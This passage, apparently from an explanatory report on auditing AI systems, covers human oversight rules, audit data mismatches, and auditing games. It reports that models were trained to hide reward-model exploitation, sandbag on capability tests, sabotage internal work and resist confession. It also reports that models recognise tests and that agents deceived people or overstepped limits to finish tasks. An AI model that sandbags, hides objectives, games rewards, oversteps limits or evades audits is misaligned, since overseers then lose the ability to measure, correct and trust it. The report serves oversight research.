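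Green accepts part of this. He does not want to hand decisions over to machines, and he thinks better design could improve review, for instance by having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that it is suitable and that the planned form of review works. The public would then have to be able to examine and approve the agency's case. Allegheny County could have offered its own results as evidence for this. The replies therefore count against Green's broadest claim, that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, but not against his demand for evidence. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for a shift from relying on individual reviewers to overseeing the whole system.

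Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green examined. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and lending. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
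- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

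The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks like the weakest part. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system, and the Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not stop the generic model from shifting people's choices. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating it directly. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a company could give its reviewers a manual, a warning and an override button without finding out whether the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

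An auditor could test the reviewers by inserting cases with known answers into their normal work, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and counting how many of each they overturn. The tests would have to cover different kinds of error, since the Allegheny staff were much better at handling scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

### Output that nobody can fully check

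A language model's output can be harder to review than the yes-or-no decision a loan officer reviews, because it may be a long contract, thousands of lines of code or an analysis in a field the reviewer never studied.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier meta-analysis, this time for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone.

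AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis also covers every kind of collaboration, from brainstorming to diagnosis, so it can't be used to estimate how often a person misses an error in AI-written work. The students who left most of their AI-drafted audit reports unchanged are more direct evidence that reviewers may change little, but they don't show how many errors reviewers miss.

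Even an excellent reviewer can catch only a limited share of errors when a model produces long documents quickly. Suppose a model drafts 300 contracts a day, 5% of them contain a serious error, and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check one. In eight hours the lawyer can check 24 contracts, or 8% of the total. Even if the lawyer never missed an error in those 24, they would catch only about one of the day's 15 bad contracts. If the company makes the lawyer approve all 300, the lawyer has 96 seconds for each.

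Those 24 checks would be more useful as an audit. If the lawyer picks contracts at random, 20 working days provide a sample of 480, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. The company could then decide whether the model is good enough to use and which kinds of contract need a full check. Sampling doesn't help the clients whose bad contracts went unread, so it suits mistakes that can be corrected later. If mistakes can't be undone, the company would have to slow the model down enough for reviewers to check every contract.

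More time helps less when reviewers lack expertise. Someone who can't tell a sound proof or diagnosis from a flawed one is like the people judging hotel reviews, and may do more harm by intervening than by staying out. It may help to divide the work so that people check only the parts they can judge. A lawyer might confirm that a contract reflects what the client asked for, while separate software checks every cross-reference. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that split a task between the person and the AI did better than the others. The researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

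## When the system tested differs from the system in use

The bank's auditors could do every calculation correctly and still describe a loan tool that differs from the one the bank uses. The bank's records might leave out people who applied by phone. The auditors' made-up applications might go through a test page that handles missing answers differently from the real website. The bank might update the tool a week after the audit. The tool might also behave differently when it detects signs that an application is a test, which is unlikely for a simple scoring formula but a concern with language models.

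### The missing half of Facebook's users

Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics a large Facebook dataset about the links people viewed, clicked and shared. Researchers had been using it for two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had accidentally left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. Feinberg reported in The Independent that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem by comparing the researchers' data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content.

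*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* came out a few weeks before Facebook announced the error, and estimated how much fake news people clicked on. An addendum gives the results of repeating the work with corrected data (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022). The table shows fake news as a share of clicks on Facebook in December 2018. The independent figures come from a panel of internet users run by the research company Nielsen.

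| Data | Fake news share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Facebook's original dataset | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, counting all links | 2.5% |

The values in the first and third rows should have been close, but they differed by three points. The researchers noticed this gap before anyone knew about the missing users, and wondered whether it came from something such as differences between phones and desktop computers.

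The last row shows the effect of a limit that Facebook had disclosed. The dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so the limit inflated the estimated share of fake news almost threefold, even after the correction. It distorted the estimate more than the hidden error did. Both problems made Facebook look worse than it was, so auditors should also check a company's data for mistakes that count against the company.

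### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers already screened them and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software that would flag fewer people and be right more often.

Journalists later obtained several versions of the model, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also consulted the firm Deloitte, data protection officials and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's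 objections led the city to drop some characteristics, but the council still wanted the city to abandon the project.

The city judged fairness by comparing this share across groups:

wrongly flagged share = applicants wrongly flagged / all applicants in the group

To measure bias in its welfare fraud model, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which counted as bias against non-Dutch applicants. If the city had instead measured the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, it would have found bias against Dutch applicants, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch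 ones. The city chose the first definition because a needless investigation harms the person investigated.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. Among cases that had not, they did the opposite. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In spring 2023 the city began a pilot on live applications.

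| Who did the screening | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked.

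On openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the model more favourably, as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives. It calls the analysis of bias inconclusive. The city gives no performance figures, so the journalists' more detailed findings are stronger evidence on performance. But the city may be right that the bias results were inconclusive. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women (22% more), the test that Imana and colleagues used on job adverts would give a Z of about 1.8, so chance could explain the difference.

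Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

Without the pilot, the city would have had only a record of careful work and a favourable test result. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. The entry still contains those claims, along with a note that the tool is no longer in use.

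Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the poor performance to the training data. More than half of the cases in that data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A cutoff based on such data would flag too many ordinary applicants, and the city could have fixed that by raising the cutoff. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. An audit of past cases can't rule out such problems, because the applicants and the way staff use the tool may both change.

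A live trial exposes real people to a system that may be faulty. The city could have reduced that risk by first scoring new applications without acting on the scores. It also needed to compare the model with its caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer measure their bias alongside the model's.

### Matching the test to the product

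Auditors can look for mismatches without first knowing what has gone wrong, as Giglietto did by comparing official data with another source. Knowing what results are plausible also helps. In its early test, Smart Check flagged 35% of Dutch applicants and 53% of non-Dutch applicants. Anyone who knew that caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries had reason to ask whether the test cases were typical or the cutoff was too low.

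Unannounced repeat tests, like the ones in Gujarat, can reveal whether a system still behaves as it did during the audit. They are most useful when the auditor uses the same website or app as ordinary customers, because a special test connection may lead to a different version. If the results differ, the auditor must find out whether the system changed or the first result was a fluke.

Auditors need a record of exactly what they tested, including the model version, settings, any cutoff and the date. Amsterdam was unusually open, but when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain.

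Updates can be dangerous when nobody checks how they affect the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Analyses blamed a control software update released without adequate review, and pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors. Davis and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system around it.

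Even the wording of a test question can matter more than the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute asked 17 text models, in realistic scenarios, whether they were human or AI. The models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Question phrasing explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who writes a few artificial questions may therefore learn little about how a chatbot answers its users.

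### Models that respond to who is asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally gives the model the email address of the person using it. When researchers run the tool automatically, it leaves the address out and sends slightly different instructions. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues rebuilt the normal instructions before testing whether the user's identity affects the model. The nonprofit lab Transluce published their study, *User awareness in frontier models*, in August 2026.

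The researchers used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public. They paired every identity with the same questions, then compared Claude's average responses to each person with its responses to the general public.

With the well-known AI figures, Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said. It estimated its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower and graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 percentage points on questions about its own behaviour and 10 percentage points on borderline harmful requests. Its rate of outright refusal barely changed.

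Shifts this small would seldom change an audit's conclusion, but the shifts were larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. Confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users for 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

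The averages for Claude probably overstate the effect on a typical task. Zhong and colleagues chose models and tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot and dropped several that had not, mostly tasks with more objective answers. They also mainly measured answers to set questions rather than how well models did important work. Still, invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an evaluator's work email address might slightly alter a result.

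Reading the model's written reasoning would not have revealed this. In the main Claude runs, an AI judge found mentions of a recognised user in 0.84% of trials and of a possible test in 1.5%. Mentions of the user were far more common in some older models. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

### How well models recognise tests

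To measure whether models can tell a test from real use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The share of answers pointing to a test became the transcript's score. They then calculated

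AUROC = P(test scores higher than real use) + ½ × P(equal scores)

for a test and a real transcript picked at random. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Developers have since released newer models. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

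These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, an assumption nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. Writing style also affected the results, since every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, whichever company had made the judging model.

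Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then got it to behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. Outside auditors rarely have the white-box access this requires. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The public therefore got no verdict, though a favourable one would have been hard to interpret.

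Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results alongside a measure of how recognisable the test is. Readers could then give less weight to good behaviour in an obvious test.

### Would sampling real use solve the problem?

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need "to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." In real conversations, the requests come from actual users, so there is no test for the model to recognise. Steinhardt doubts that checking random conversations is enough, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

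OpenAI partly addresses this objection by testing unreleased models on recent conversations. Its staff remove the old model's reply, have the new model write another, then search the new replies for failures and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they can check these estimates against real traffic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method generally outperformed traditional tests. For GPT-5.4, when the rate of an unwanted behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

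The method can find a new model's failures before release, but only in the kinds of conversation people already have. It can't show what users will attempt once a model can do something new. Even a large sample is likely to miss very rare failures. Work with software tools is harder to replay than chat, because the files and websites involved may have changed. Steinhardt's objection therefore still holds for the rare and unfamiliar failures that worry people most about frontier models, and auditors need purpose-built tests for those. Chiodo's approach is better for common failures, because a sample of real use shows how often they happen.

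Privacy makes it hard for outsiders to use either form of sampling. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explore whether published conversations could replace private ones. However, people who agree to publish their chats may not be typical users. If a developer supplies the conversations instead, auditors will have to check that none are missing, as researchers eventually had to do with Facebook's data.

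## Measuring auditors with AI models whose flaws are known

OpenAI can compare its forecasts with real traffic because common failures eventually show up there. A rare or well-hidden flaw may never show up, and then nobody learns that the audit missed it. Without knowing how many flaws exist, nobody can calculate what share an auditor found. An auditor who reports 12 flaws may have found all of them or 12 out of 100.

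Auditing games measure how well auditors find flaws. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team audits the model without knowing what the flaw is. If the first team also includes some sound models, the game also measures false alarms.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can score well by exploiting them instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

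Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training and repeated them on an open model:

1. The model read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The researchers left five out, and the rebuilt model exploited those as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.
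3. A last round of training taught it not to reveal that aim under questioning.

An auditor could easily notice a stray film recommendation in an answer about photosynthesis. The hard part was working out why it was there.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training had up to three days to find the model's objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data all succeeded. The fourth had only black-box access and failed. The successful teams searched the training data for odd behaviors they had noticed in the model, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

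The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the same teams had both. There were also only four teams. Even if they were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% for this one flaw.

Some black-box tricks worked on the original model. It had learned not to reveal its objective when answering as the assistant, so auditors asked it to write the user's next message instead. In 1.2% of samples, this revealed information about the biases. Asking it to complete a description of the assistant's strange behaviour worked in 11.4%. The rebuilt model had the same objective, but slightly different training made it much harder to question. After its third stage of training, both tricks almost never worked.

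### Replacing the human teams with agents

People can play a particular auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each audit with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the same audit and change one tool at a time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents.

The first agent investigated the model from the human game and found its objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so probably either the copies tended to miss the same things or the combining agent failed to recognise some correct answers.

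The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent looked for any worrying behaviour and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read.

Searching the training data and looking inside the model were the most useful methods for finding the hidden objective, as in the human game. But Anthropic developed the first agent on the same model it used for the final test, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

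### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of flawed models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess by one of two methods. Covering every combination took 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

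An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could chat with the model in every audit. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| One of three prompting tricks, which the agent had to run itself | 34.5–35.0% |
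| A helper model that made the target complete many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that made the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that started many of the target's replies for it | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access. White-box tools helped on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, averaging 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training against confession, they scored three to four percentage points lower than chat. These results seem to conflict with the human game, in which only the black-box team failed, but none of the AuditBench tools let the agent search the training data.

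How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A developer who tried a tool only on the easiest models could badly overestimate how well it works.

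The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is much less capable than the best current ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how tools and models compare than of what a current agent would find. Every audited model had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't measure false alarms.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Many tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers found three reasons.

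In two thirds of the audits where the agent could make the model complete raw text, it never tried. Working alone, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the helper model reliably exposed with this method. The helper made a difference because it applied the method to many inputs without waiting for the agent to decide to use it.

Other tools distracted the agent. The summaries of an earlier audit mostly concerned dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from them. They were better at finding a model that gave in to users who were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 audits compared with 17 for chat alone. But for a model that put animal welfare ahead of helping users, they succeeded in only 37 audits, compared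 with 60 for chat alone. The honesty tool did more harm, because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have.

The agent could also see the right evidence and misread it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the tasks. A sparse autoencoder showed internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating.

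A tool could help a great deal when the agent did follow up a clue. Using chat alone, the agent found one group's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits. It found the bias in eight when it also had sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to AI governance and prompted it to ask about specific laws.

An auditor has limited time, so a tool has to be more useful than whatever the auditor would otherwise have done. Testing the tool alone doesn't account for the work the auditor gives up to use it.

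### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. If a model deliberately does badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could end up with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

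One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model unless their input contained a password. By supplying the password, the team could prove that the models still had the hidden ability. One sandbagger underperformed on many kinds of test, and the other only on computer security exercises.

The team also made the sound models look suspicious. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it scored poorly for its apparent size.

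The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

| | Sandbaggers caught | Sound models wrongly flagged | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

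Someone tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the only model the auditors recommended for release was a sandbagger.

The human auditors had some of the same trouble with tools as the AI agents. A classifier trained to detect deception from internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests. It also raised false alarms, partly because of the double negatives, and the auditors did not trust it, though relying on it would have made their predictions somewhat better.

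Training worked best, and a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. The auditors ran out of time before trying training on the security exercises, where the second sandbagger was underperforming, or on the padded model. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have corrected both mistakes.

Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved after the same training, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging.

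### How Petri conducts an audit

Several of these studies used Petri, an open-source automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. A user writes a short "seed instruction", for example to find out whether a model will cover up a mistake at work. An auditor model turns this into a scenario that gives the target model a job and simulated tools. According to Anthropic, the auditor then sends messages, makes up the results of the target's tool calls, and rewinds the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

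This lets a small team test far more scenarios than it could build by hand. In its first release, Anthropic's *Petri* tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri can go wrong at each step. The auditor may invent an implausible user or an obvious trap, which lets the target recognise the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies: rewriting the seed instructions and having another model reject unrealistic messages before the target sees them. Together, these reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. The researchers developed both using cases in which models said they were being tested, and had no firm evidence of how much the remedies reduced unspoken awareness.

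To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious and placed them later in the conversation, but some models then missed them. A model that misses these opportunities gets a good score even though it never had to resist misbehaving.

The scores are also hard to interpret alone, and they don't show how often a model would deceive its users. If half the seed instructions invite deception, a model will probably get a worse deception score than if a tenth do. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models that went through the same scenarios.

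Finally, the worst behaviour may not show up in averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's internal work, without training them to hide it, and added two sound models. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then used the results to classify all five models correctly in under two hours.

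Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, and Petri had usually scored those transcripts correctly. The human auditor found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averages can hide such transcripts. If 20 of 2,100 scored 1.0 for sabotage instead of 0.1, the average would rise by less than 0.01, which is easy to miss among other odd behaviour. The sound models in this game behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models, which made such a rise even harder to notice.

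Catching three out of three is encouraging, but the sample is small. An auditor who catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

### Audits of clinical models and scientific code

Automated auditors do much better when a system has few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

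A script the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to meet the researchers' threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the audited model. A hospital would need someone to sort through the reports.

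*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports every hit rate with its false alarm rate. An AI auditor read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if the auditor raised a serious objection in any reading.

| Programs | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code that had already passed some tests | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole research problem given as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
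| The same scientific code, with one step given as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The last two rows cover identical programs. Under the original task description, the auditor sometimes objected to correct code because one step did not solve the entire problem. Rewriting the description removed nearly half of the false alarms but also some of the correct detections.

Even the improved version would take a lot of work to use if most programs were correct. In a batch of 1,000 programs of which 100 were faulty, it would flag about 73 faulty programs and 324 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged programs would be faulty.

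Dong also compared the AI auditor with fixed checks that trace each number in a scientific report back to its source. The fixed checks caught all 49 reports whose numbers did not match, but missed all 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave sound reasons for 21. A laboratory therefore has good reason to use both.

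In Dong's tests of results and data, some of the AI auditor's apparent false alarms pointed to real mistakes Dong had made when preparing the supposedly clean material. Auditing games can have the same problem, since a "sound" model may have flaws that nobody planted.

People also find it hard to detect deliberate deception in research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people with full records of research projects did little better than chance at spotting deliberate tampering.

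### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training the model on one subject, which changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A flaw that develops gradually might be more spread out. Models trained on documents describing their flaw are also more likely to mention it, which helps explain why they were the easiest to audit in AuditBench.

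These flaws may also be unusually hard to find. The UK team trained its models specifically to defeat the auditors, and trained them to underperform directly, so the models didn't have to reason about whether to do it. A model that came up with such a plan itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, though Taylor and colleagues point out that it might instead adapt to resist the auditors' methods.

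The training can also distort the results by damaging the model, which can make an auditing tool look useless. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had lost some of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and their reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method that kept the rule. The logit lens, a white-box tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions partway through its calculations, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

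Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by blending the flawed model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed model's weights

The flaw is at full strength when *q* = 1 and disappears when *q* = 0. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the flaw and most of the model's normal behaviour. This makes the test model more realistic, but someone still chose and planted the flaw.

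Most auditors in these games also know there is something to find. The AuditBench agent was instructed to identify a planted behaviour, so it had a reason to keep looking after an hour of normal answers. A real auditor has to decide when to stop, and may have a client waiting for a clean report. Adding models without planted flaws, as Taylor, Treutlein and their colleagues did, makes a game more realistic, but the auditors still expect flaws to be much more common than they may be in practice.

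Auditing agents have found some behaviours that nobody planted. While testing Claude 4, Anthropic's third agent noticed one that the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many other unplanted behaviours these agents missed, so such finds can't be used to estimate their hit rate. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is also unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

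A hit rate from a game therefore can't be applied directly to a real audit. Failures in a game are more informative than successes. If an audit misses a saboteur that makes no attempt to hide, nobody should rely on it to catch one that does. Catching the obvious saboteur is only a minimum test. Games are also useful for comparing tools, provided the ranking holds across models trained in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind will most resemble a future frontier model with a real flaw.

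## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

The saboteur game tested how well Anthropic checks a model before release. But developers also use models for their own research before releasing them, and a failure there could do harm. METR assessed this kind of risk in two exercises in 2026.

| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
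| Main question | Could AI agents inside a company operate without permission and get away with it? | How much is AI speeding up the company's own AI research? |
| Access | The most capable internal models, some private information, and a test of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside | Private data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and about 15 staff interviews |
| Main conclusion | Agents could plausibly start a small operation but could not hide a large one | Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before |

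### Agents running without permission

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first exercise. AI agents already did a lot of engineering work at the four companies, and METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It looked separately at what the agents could do, whether they would try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

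METR tested agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which would help a rogue deployment survive.

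METR then collected incidents of bad behaviour from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what the agent had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

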